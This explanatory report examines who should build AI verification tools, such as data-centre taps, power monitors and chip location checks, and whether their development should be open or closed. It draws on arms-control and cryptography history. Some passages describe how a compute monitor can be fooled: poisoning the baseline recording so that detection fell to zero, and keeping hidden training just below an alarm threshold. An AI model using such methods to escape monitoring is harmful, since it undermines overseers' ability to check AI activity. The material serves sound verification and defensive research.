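# Open and closed development of AI verification tools

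## What AI verification tools check, and who has to trust them

AI verification tools are hardware and software that produce evidence about whether a claim about an AI system is true. A regulator could use one to check that a company serves its customers the same model that passed a safety test. Two governments could use them to check that neither is training a model that an agreement forbids. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists other things the tools might check: how many AI chips a party has, where the chips are, what data went into training, and whether a system is being used in a particular sector such as the military. Most of the tools are still prototypes or proposals.

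Two parties, who may be rivals, have to trust an AI verification tool. The party under inspection has to let the tool in, and the party that asked for the inspection has to believe the result. Development can be open, so that outsiders can read the design and code and perhaps contribute, or closed, so that one company or government keeps them to itself. Many arrangements fall between the two. Whether a wary government would accept a particular arrangement depends on what the tool checks and what could go wrong with it.

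### One claim about one data centre

Suppose a company tells a foreign government that a data centre runs only a model both have approved, and is not training a new one. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while inference uses a finished model to answer requests. The company's claim combines two examples from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification prototypes and so has a stake in the field. Amodo wrote it after AI company employees, in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back such tools. Other rules would produce other claims, but the work of checking them overlaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine possible rules, from compulsory safety tests to limits on military models, and finds that much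 of the difficulty in checking each one is establishing which models, data and code actually ran.

The company's own word does not establish that. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observed that people outside an AI developer are often badly placed to judge whether its actions match its stated principles. A written report or activity log is more detailed than a promise, but the company produces it and can leave things out. The UN board's brief accepts self-reporting as a starting point but concludes that it cannot replace outside oversight.

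An inspector using human senses alone could learn a data centre's layout, its hardware inventory and how its machines connect, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). This is useful for counting chips, but it reveals almost nothing about whether they are training a model or serving one, because a rack looks much the same in either case. The world also has millions of AI chips, too many for frequent inspection by hand.

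Baker and colleagues give three reasons why the government also cannot rely on questioning the company's public chatbot. The company may be running other models that it never offers to the public, it may recognise the test and answer accordingly, and the government cannot tell from a model's answers how the company trained it.

The second half of the claim, that no training is going on, is harder to prove. A company can show that it has a model by running it, but to show that it has no other, it needs evidence about everything else the machines might be doing. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in the fact that computing power is finite. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and the company can account for the full working time of 9,500, any hidden work there can use at most the capacity of the other 500. Finding undeclared chips in other buildings requires a separate search.

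Physical sensors are one way to do this accounting. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned the pattern of the declared work, without any examples of training, and flagged departures from it. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched the declaration.

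The weak point was the recording of "normal" activity, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. Kimpson slipped 18 five-second windows of training into the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. Detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero, and the monitor raised no alarm. The experiment also used only one chip and a small model, and it did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

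A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install but would reveal less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to disguise, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter detects the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. Other work with the same rhythm would also trigger a detection. Power readings of this kind do not identify the approved model, so the first half of the claim needs a different tool.

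### Two parties and two tests

In the literature, the prover is the party whose AI system or data centre is under scrutiny, and the verifier is the party that wants the claim checked. Baker and colleagues borrowed the terms from computer security. In the example, the company is the prover and the foreign government is the verifier, but under a treaty between two states, each would probably be both.

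In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the worst case from both the prover and the verifier. A malicious prover, perhaps a government working with all its domestic companies, wants to run forbidden work undetected. A malicious verifier wants to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data. Cankaya assumes that both would rather stay hidden than cheat openly, so even imperfect detection has some value.

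A tool therefore has to pass two tests, authentication and certification, whose names come from nuclear arms control. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 paper by Brotz from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines both. Authentication is how the verifier gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data, and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance. Certification is how the prover gains confidence that the equipment is safe in its facility and will reveal nothing sensitive beyond what the agreement requires. Brotz summarizes both as the question of whether the device does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

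The term "authentication" can mislead, since computer engineers mostly use it for proving who someone is. Usage varies even within arms control. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies the term to data, while American specialists apply it to equipment.

A network tap, which copies the traffic passing along a cable, could be installed in the example data centre. If the company has planted a function in the tap that drops part of the traffic during training, the tap should fail authentication. If the government has planted one that smuggles out customers' messages, the tap should fail certification. Either party can rule out the danger it cares about by building the tap itself, but the other party then has good reason to refuse it.

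*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes this problem for nuclear equipment. Authentication and certification are each fairly straightforward alone, but they conflict because both parties want to be the last to examine the device in private, and because a barrier that protects the prover's secrets also hides evidence from the verifier.

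Power sensors for AI chips create the same conflict. Harack and colleagues note that readings of a chip's power use taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from the computation, while aggregated readings do not carry the same risk. Kimpson's probe took almost 200,000 readings a second. A meter that takes two readings a second is far easier to certify, but it gives the verifier much less information.

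The verifier may also have secrets. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test for knowledge of how to make biological weapons may itself contain that knowledge, and that a prover who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

### The technical vocabulary, applied to the claim

Most proposals combine a handful of techniques. Each supports some part of the claim about the data centre and leaves another part open.

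A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The approved model's weights may fill terabytes, but their hash fits on one line of an agreement. Anyone who later has a copy of the weights can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

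A commitment uses a hash to fix data in advance without revealing it. Each hour, the company could combine its log of work, x, with a random number, r, and send the government only the hash c = H(r, x). The random number prevents anyone from testing guesses about the log's contents. Later, the government picks some records at random, the company reveals them, and the government checks them against the hashes it received. If the company commits to each record separately, a few disclosures can test a very large log. If a fraction f of the records is false and the government checks k records, its chance of missing every false one is roughly (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the records are false and the government checks 300, that chance is about 5%.

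The commitment stops the company from rewriting its log afterwards, but it does not ensure that the log is true, and sampling cannot reveal work that the company never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that gap by having the verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The prover must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

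One way for the government to check that a record is true is recomputation, which means running the recorded request through the approved model again and comparing the results. Even honest runs can differ, because language models choose their words partly at random and chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of this variation by having both runs use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The method distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. The check needs a trusted machine that holds the approved weights, and if the weights are secret, the parties have to agree where to keep that machine and who guards it.

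In attestation, a chip hashes the software it loads at startup and signs the result with a key stored inside the chip. The government then checks the signature. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the advantage as getting information from the chip instead of the operator. In the example, the chip could attest to a program that accepts only weights with the approved hash and contains no training code. That would cover both halves of the claim, but only for the chips that take part.

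Attestation usually comes as part of confidential computing, in which a program runs in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer confidential computing. With it, the government could supply a test and the company its model, and each would learn only the result. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists the limits. The parties must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and how they manage the keys, protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited, and current versions are typically impractical for the largest models. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

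A zero-knowledge proof would let the government check a company's claim mathematically, without trusting the chip. The company would prove a statement such as "there are weights with this hash, and running them on this request gives this answer", and the government would learn nothing else about the weights. For a long time, such proofs took many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference itself. Speakers at the FAR.AI workshop described rapid progress over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the largest models now look plausible within some years. Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes, so it would not rule out training on other chips in the building.

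Engineers compare such schemes by their trusted computing base, meaning all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For attestation, this includes the chip, its built-in software and the factory that installed the key. For recomputation, it includes the trusted machine and whatever captured the original records. A small base leaves fewer places to hide a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone read, alter or disable the system. Researchers disagree about how much inspection can achieve here. Cankaya would distrust any digital chip, even an inspected one, unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it domestically. Harack and colleagues think existing technology allows rivals to verify hardware and code together, but that much of it would need rebuilding for the purpose.

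### Four meanings of "open"

People who call for open verification tools may be asking for quite different things. For the network tap in the example, "open" could mean any of these:

- The design and code are public. Anybody can look for flaws or build a copy, and the company and the government both know what the tap is supposed to do.
- Several parties take part in development. Engineers from both sides write the requirements, design the tap and test it, and they may keep the result secret from everyone else.
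- Outsiders can inspect manufacture and the installed devices. They can follow production, pick out samples and examine the tap in its rack, which is the only way to learn whether it matches the drawings.
- The parties share control of keys and updates. No single company or government can change the tap's software, or sign data in its name, without the others.

Harack and colleagues distinguish public development from development by teams from rival states, and argue that parts of a verification system need one or the other. They favor public development for some parts because even the great powers, working together, might miss a flaw that testers around the world would find, particularly if there were prize money for finding it. But public testing of a design doesn't protect against a factory that builds something else, or a vendor who later sends out a malicious update.

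A verification tool can run open code on closed hardware. In a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, as Harack describes it, the parties could all inspect the code before it ran on data that each kept private from the others. If they ran the same code on a commercial chip with confidential computing, they could still inspect the code, but one vendor would control the chip's design and keys. They would depend on that vendor to know that the chip had run the code they inspected and nothing else.

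Whether the AI model should be open is a separate question. A public tool can check a secret model, which is the purpose of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Harack and colleagues want both sides to be able to verify the checking equipment, but want some of the test material to remain completely secret. Conversely, a proprietary tool could check a model whose weights anyone can download. Public weights would make recomputation easier, since the government could run the model on its own machines. The company would still have to protect its customers' messages, and the government would still have to find out whether the data centre was running that model.

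## Choosing who builds the tool

A company could develop the network tap as a product, a public project could develop it in the open, engineers from the two parties could design it together, or each party could build its own. The choice affects who could hide something in the tap, who might find it, and how soon the parties have a tap they can use.

### Four possible builders

Single-vendor control means one company designs the tool, holds its keys and issues its updates. It is probably the quickest route, because companies already sell security chips and tamper-resistant casings. In *Part III* of a series on security processors for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. They doubt that commercial products would be good enough for long. Companies design them to resist commercial threats and rush new chips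 to market, and buyers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is. The security features may also be so closely tied to the rest of a company's chip that other manufacturers could not copy them. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any check built into the AI chip itself.

A public open-source project lets anyone read the design and propose changes. Aarne and Petrie point to promising examples: OpenTitan, a design for a security chip; seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires; and Caliptra, a block of circuitry that lets a data-centre chip attest to its own software. Such projects usually have little money, though governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. Baker and colleagues list open, heavily vetted hardware for secure startup, confidential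 computing and tamper protection among the things that still need to be developed.

On a joint team, engineers have to justify their choices to colleagues from the other side. Aarne and Petrie think this would make a subtle backdoor much harder to hide, because a choice that nobody could defend on technical grounds would stand out. The drawbacks are that the two sides have to negotiate every requirement, and the engineers may teach each other things their governments want to keep secret.

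If the parties cannot work together, each can supply its own equipment. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that contains a security processor from each party and locks if the two outputs differ. The parties don't have to trust each other's processors, though they do have to agree on what the processors should do.

| | One vendor | Public project | Joint team | Each side builds its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
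| Who could insert a backdoor? | The vendor, a supplier, or a government with power over either | A contributor who wins the maintainers' trust, or whoever packages the release | A member who can pass off a weakness as a sensible choice | Each side, in its own part |
| Who could find it? | The vendor's staff, and outsiders able to take the product apart | Anyone who looks | The other side's engineers, and outsiders if the team publishes | The other side, if the two results disagree |
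| How fast is it? | Months, if the hardware exists | Often years for new hardware, less for software | Probably years | The two sides work in parallel, once they agree on a specification |
| Who pays? | The vendor, and its customers through prices | Donors, governments and companies that use the code | The governments that want the tool | Each side, at a higher total cost |
| Who answers for failure? | The vendor, under its contracts and the law of its home country | Usually nobody, because open-source licences disclaim liability | The parties, under their agreement | The side whose part failed |

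Choosing who builds the tool does not settle whether to publish its design or code. A joint team can publish its design or keep it secret, and a vendor can publish some of its code. The case for publishing starts from an old rule about ciphers.

### The argument for openness

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them was that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that an army should be able to lose it to the enemy without harm. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can change a key overnight, but it cannot replace every cipher machine each time the enemy captures one. People now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and the argument for open verification tools builds on it:

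1. A verification tool should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except its keys.
2. Publishing the design of such a tool therefore gives an opponent little help.
3. Publication lets many more people look for flaws and backdoors.
4. A rival government will not rely on a tool that it cannot examine.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies even more strongly to verification tools than to ciphers. An enemy has to capture a cipher machine to study it, whereas the prover has the tap in its own building for years and can photograph it, measure it and perhaps open it. A tap whose security depended on the prover not knowing how it worked would therefore not stay secure for long.

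However, the principle only tests the design, so a vendor can build a tap that passes and still keep the drawings secret. Some parts of the tap may also fail the test. Aarne and Petrie note that physical protection is a much less established science than cryptography. Drawings of a tamper-proof casing could show an attacker where to drill, and nobody can prove that the casing will hold using the kind of mathematical analysis applied to ciphers. Publishing the tap's hashing code therefore adds little risk, but publishing the casing's design could add a good deal.

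### How well public review finds flaws

If n people check a piece of code independently, and each has a chance p of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, one reviewer misses the flaw 90% of the time, and 30 reviewers all miss it about 4% of the time. Publishing the code increases the number of people who could check it, but n is only the number who do. Reviewers also tend to overlook the same things, so the chance that they all miss a flaw is higher than the formula suggests.

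The Heartbleed bug shows how few people can be involved in checking widely used open-source code. OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts a large share of the world's web traffic. One of its functions let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending the server a short text and its length, which the server used to send the text back. The code did not check that the stated length was true, so an attacker could send one letter, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive that much of the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. One person wrote the code, one person reviewed it, and the project released it in March 2012.

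The flaw became public in April 2014, after just over two years. Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, found it while auditing the code, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently while improving a product that tests software from the outside. Mehta's method needed the source code, but Codenomicon's would have worked on a closed product too. Hundreds of thousands of websites depended on OpenSSL at the time, but it had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

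Heartbleed was an accident, but someone deliberately put a backdoor in xz Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project helpful changes for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired volunteer maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, and two of them, in February and March 2024, contained code that would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected machines.

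Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the backdoor in xz Utils and reported it on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release and before most stable Linux systems had adopted it. Access to the code helped him trace the delay, but he noticed it while measuring performance, not while reviewing xz Utils. Reading the public repository might not have revealed the backdoor, because Jia Tan had disguised most of it as test files and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release.

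A public design can also contain a flaw that reviewers find but cannot remove. Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random numbers that software uses to make its keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as a standard in 2006, after the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted it. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. It starts with a secret number s, then derives its output from the point sQ and its next secret number from the point sP. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can work out sQ from the output, multiply it by d to get sP, and predict all later output. The standard leaves 16 bits out of each output, so working out sQ requires trying only 65,536 possibilities.

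Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, explained this at a conference in August 2007, little more than a year after the standard was published. They showed that a backdoor was possible, but nobody outside the NSA could show that the agency knew d. The standard stayed in force until September 2013, when press reports on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden led NIST to advise against using it. By then companies had built it into products. In 2015 one of these companies, the network equipment maker Juniper, discovered that an intruder had replaced the point Q in its firewalls, presumably with one whose d the intruder knew.

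Anyone could read the standard, but NIST had not published a convincing account of where P and Q came from. Unexplained numbers can also be harmless. The NSA was involved in the design of DES, an American standard cipher from the 1970s, and people suspected for years that its unexplained tables hid a weakness. The tables turned out to protect the cipher against an attack that academic researchers discovered only later, although the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key. Published drawings do not explain the choices behind a design. To avoid such doubts, Aarne and Petrie would have an international review require a reason for each choice.

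These cases support a modest version of the claim that publication exposes flaws, which is that it gives reviewers a chance to find them. How good that chance is depends on whether anyone pays the reviewers to look, whether they are given the designers' reasons, and whether they see the same files that users install. AI systems now make searching code for flaws much cheaper for both defenders and attackers.

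### Whether governments refuse devices they cannot examine

In the second half of the twentieth century, over 120 countries bought closed cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and used them for their most sensitive messages. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had its engineers weaken the machines so that the two agencies could read the customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in 2020, using internal intelligence histories.

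Customers had the machines in their own buildings for decades, but that didn't enable them to judge the cipher. Some grew suspicious, especially after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but many kept buying. Employees sometimes came closer to the truth. According to the Post, Crypto AG fired an engineer in 1977 after the NSA suddenly became unable to read Syrian messages, because the engineer had apparently fixed the weakness for Syria.

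So some governments will rely on a device they cannot examine. But the Soviet Union and China, whose messages the CIA most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. Their behaviour is a better guide than that of the 120 customers for a verification tool that the United States and China would both have to accept.

China's treatment of Nvidia's chips is a more recent test. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator asserted that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. According to Tang, its evidence was remarks by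 unnamed American AI experts. The regulator also pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. One bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of such chips.

Nvidia denied the allegation that week and then published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a hidden control would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia said that product security comes from internal testing, independent validation and compliance with international standards. The reply did not name anyone who had validated the H20 or offer the chip's design for inspection, so it gave a Chinese official who doubted Nvidia's word no independent evidence.

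Some of the argument was about what counts as a backdoor. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) carried a commentary warning that attackers could exploit any mandatory tracking mechanism. CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group that supports the bill, responds to such concerns by saying that a location check would be visible to the chip's owner, while a backdoor is hidden by definition. It also says the bill does not require a kill switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes a similar point and adds that Nvidia's underlying worry is losing the trust of customers abroad. The campaign group's argument holds only if owners can check for themselves what the tracking software does.

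Chinese authorities then restricted the chips, most strictly in sensitive settings. In August 2025 they discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that a month later the regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. By January 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to let private companies buy the more powerful H200 for commercial use. The exceptions were the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions* (2026).

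Distrust may be only part of the explanation, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and was reportedly considering a rule that buyers of Nvidia chips must buy domestic ones as well. A government can cite security concerns to justify a policy that has commercial motives. Anyone who wants to keep a foreign verification device out of a data centre could cite the same concerns, but this is harder if inspectors from the host country have taken the device apart.

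A developer can let a government examine a device without publishing the design. From 2010, Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, paid for a centre in the English town of Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its source code under the supervision of British intelligence. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because of poor engineering and partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they read was the code in the installed equipment. Britain decided the next year to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after new American sanctions made the company's future supplies uncertain. The arrangement gave British officials knowledge of the equipment, but other countries had to rely on Britain's findings or negotiate their own access.

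### How much of its location software Nvidia has published

Nvidia has since released its own tracking software and made part of it public. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring service, later called Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia described as optional and which customers would install themselves. The service reports the temperature, power use and faults of AI chips, and can help locate them. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, the software estimates a chip's country from the time it takes to exchange messages with servers that Nvidia runs.

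The method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a question and receives the answer t milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away. An answer after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip has to sign its answer with a key that never leaves it, because otherwise another computer near the server could answer in its place. Everyone else has to trust whoever runs the servers and checks the signatures.

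Nvidia has published the code for its *fleet intelligence agent*, the program that runs on the customer's machine, under a licence that lets anybody read, change and reuse it. The code includes the parts that enrol a machine, collect evidence for attestation and send out health data. Nvidia points out that customers can also save sample output to see what the agent collects. The code and sample output give the prover part of what it needs for certification, its check that a tool leaks nothing it should not.

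The agent depends on software and services that outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide lists a separate Nvidia package, whose name ends in "proprietary", as a requirement. Nvidia runs the cloud service that receives the data, and another Nvidia service compares each chip's signed measurements with reference values that Nvidia supplies. The signatures trace back to an Nvidia key. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide says that the agent collects health and system data but doesn't mention it measuring location, which suggests that Nvidia estimates the location on its side. The agent does have a "compute zone" field, but Nvidia's command reference describes it as an optional label that the operator enters.

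A customer can therefore check much of the data that leaves its facility, but a foreign government could not check how Nvidia determines where a chip is or whether its software is intact. Fleet Intelligence does not verify the software on the H20 and H200, because it offers attestation only on newer generations of chips.

In November 2026, Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately considered the bill's tracking requirements quite feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An American industry association to which Nvidia belongs had called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia had enough control over information about its chips to keep their capabilities from the public while Congress debated them.

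On November 30 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service. The service had been largely optional until then, and operators will use it to prove their chips' location in audits by the US Commerce Department, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips. A sales executive at a company that serves Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the service if that helped customers get approval for chips.

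Within a year, an optional maintenance service had become a condition of doing business that supports American export controls. The announcement changed the agent's purpose without requiring a change to its code, so customers could not have foreseen this even by reading every line. Chinese officials who warned of tracking in 2025 can now cite the change.

Some American analysts also object to leaving the servers with the vendor. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that location checks are affordable and useful for generating leads on smuggling but have serious shortcomings. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department operate the servers. That would address the conflict created by Nvidia's interest in selling chips, but it would not reassure a government that distrusts the Commerce Department.

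### The case for closed development

Publishing a tool may help people evade it. For example, an operator who knew the alarm threshold of Kimpson's power monitor could keep hidden training just below it. But the threshold is a setting, so the verifier can keep it private even if the monitor's code is public, like the key in Kerckhoffs's scheme. It is easier to discover than a good cryptographic key, though, because an operator could gradually increase a harmless load until the inspectors reacted.

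Random sampling relies on a better kind of secret, which is the choice of records to check. The company in the example can know exactly how the government will check its activity log, because it has to commit to the log before the government picks any records. When a tool's only secrets are fresh random choices, publishing the rest of its design does little harm. Designers whose tool needs a secret threshold could treat that as a weakness to reduce.

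Test questions are harder to deal with. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST, wants public tests of AI systems alongside a classified process. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, responds to the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade. He argues that cryptography settled the matter decades ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The analogy holds for the method of testing, such as the software that runs the test and the scoring rules, but not for the questions. A published cipher still has a secret key, but once the questions are public, nothing secret is left to stop a company from training its model to pass.

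Keeping the questions and thresholds secret leaves the prover exposed to an unfair test. To address this, the verifier could commit to them beforehand by sending the prover a hash of the file that contains them. If the prover later disputed the result, an arbiter whom both sides accept could open the file and confirm that the verifier had not changed it. This secrecy protects particular data for a limited time and is no reason to hide the tool's design.

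Trade secrets give a vendor a stronger reason to hide a design. An AI chip takes years of expensive work to develop, and no company would publish all of that work so that a treaty could function. This is hardly a problem for a separate device such as the tap, which doesn't need to contain anything commercially valuable, but it is a problem for attestation, which depends on circuits and built-in software deep inside the chip. Caliptra partly solves it. Competing companies, including Nvidia, developed this open component together because none of them gains much from having a private version. But an open component inside a closed chip protects only what it controls, so the parties would still need some way to check the rest, perhaps a confidential review like Huawei's.

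Export controls can make an open project legally simpler than a confidential joint team. They restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to certain foreigners, so American engineers who privately shared a security chip design with Chinese colleagues might need a licence. American rules generally exempt technology that is already public. Both kinds of project would still face restrictions on physical equipment and classified knowledge. If the best tamper protection comes from weapons programmes, it cannot be published, and each side may have to build that part itself.

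Vendors can release tools much faster than public bodies can set standards. Fleet Intelligence went from announcement to general release in about five months, on chips that customers already owned. NIST needed almost four years to choose the AES cipher through an open competition, and almost eight to produce its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Some of that time improved security. A company in a hurry might have shipped SIKE, a candidate in the second competition, before anyone found its flaw. SIKE had survived about five years of public scrutiny when, in 2022, two Belgian researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

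If governments want a tool within months, they will probably have to start with a vendor's product. That stopgap could become permanent, because everyone who has installed it will have a reason to keep it. An agreement could guard against that by setting an expiry date for the interim tool, or by limiting it to claims where a false result would do little harm.

Closed development also has a source of money, because a vendor can spread the cost of security work over its sales and can offer a service like Fleet Intelligence free to help sell chips. A public tool benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, which is how OpenSSL came to have only one full-time developer. Large technology companies put millions of dollars into neglected open-source projects after Heartbleed, so the money had been available. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US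 defence research agency DARPA as funders of verification research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has already funded the series that includes Aarne and Petrie's report. Funding must continue after the design is finished, because a tool needs people to review changes and fix faults for as long as anyone relies on it.

A company can also sign a contract and pay damages, while an open-source licence normally rules out both. Damages can help a business that buys a faulty product, but no company could compensate a government that has wrongly concluded that its rival is keeping an agreement. Contracts also did not protect Crypto AG's customers from buying rigged encryption machines. Parties that want someone to answer for an open tool could pay an organisation to maintain it and write that organisation's duties into their agreement.

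These arguments are stronger for some parts of a tool than for others, and Aarne and Petrie expect the parties to choose a builder for each part separately. They think software and a chip's logical design are relatively easy to check after someone else has written them, so the parties could adapt an existing open design. Physical protection is harder to check and may need a new design from a joint team. For the network tap, the parties might use published code for hashing traffic, have their own engineers develop the casing together, and let the verifier choose in secret which records to examine. Some governments may be too suspicious to accept even a thoroughly reviewed open design. Aarne and Petrie expect these governments to insist on a new design that their own engineers help develop from the start.

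## How rival states jointly built nuclear verification equipment

Engineers from rival states have been trying since the late 1980s to jointly develop equipment for nuclear weapons verification. They have produced a working method for measuring explosions, several prototypes for checking warheads, and a procedure for sharing a device that neither side trusts the other to build. The prototypes never became part of a treaty, partly for political reasons and partly because the engineers could not show that the electronics did only what they were supposed to do.

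### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead and not a dummy. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify what is inside. But the same measurement can reveal how much material the warhead contains and how it is arranged, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids these states from helping others to acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not show the data to most foreign inspectors.

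The usual solution is an information barrier, which keeps the inspector from seeing the measurement data. The detector and its computer sit inside a shielded casing, where the computer takes the full measurement, analyses it and turns on a green light for yes or a red light for no.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two main ways to decide whether an object passes inspection. In the attribute approach, the device checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. A template check works with a simpler detector and takes minutes, while an attribute check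 can take hours. But somebody has to store the recording, which is itself secret.

A yes-or-no display protects a secret only if the parties also limit the questions inspectors can ask, so they have to fix the thresholds in advance. If an inspector could repeat a mass measurement with a different threshold each time, every answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

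The barrier also hides the evidence an inspector would normally use to judge whether a detector is working. Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design a machine that shows green whenever the country wants.

### A procedure for sharing one device

In the nuclear literature the prover is usually called the host, and the verifier the inspector or monitoring party. Since both want the last look at the device, MacArthur and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, proposed this procedure in 2012:

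1. Both parties agree on what the device must do and design it together, taking account of the host's secrecy rules and the building where they will use it. Each keeps a full copy of the design. Neither may add a sealed component or a secret key that the other cannot examine.
2. The host examines several identical copies of the device and certifies them as safe to use.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The parties put any others into storage under a joint seal, as spares.
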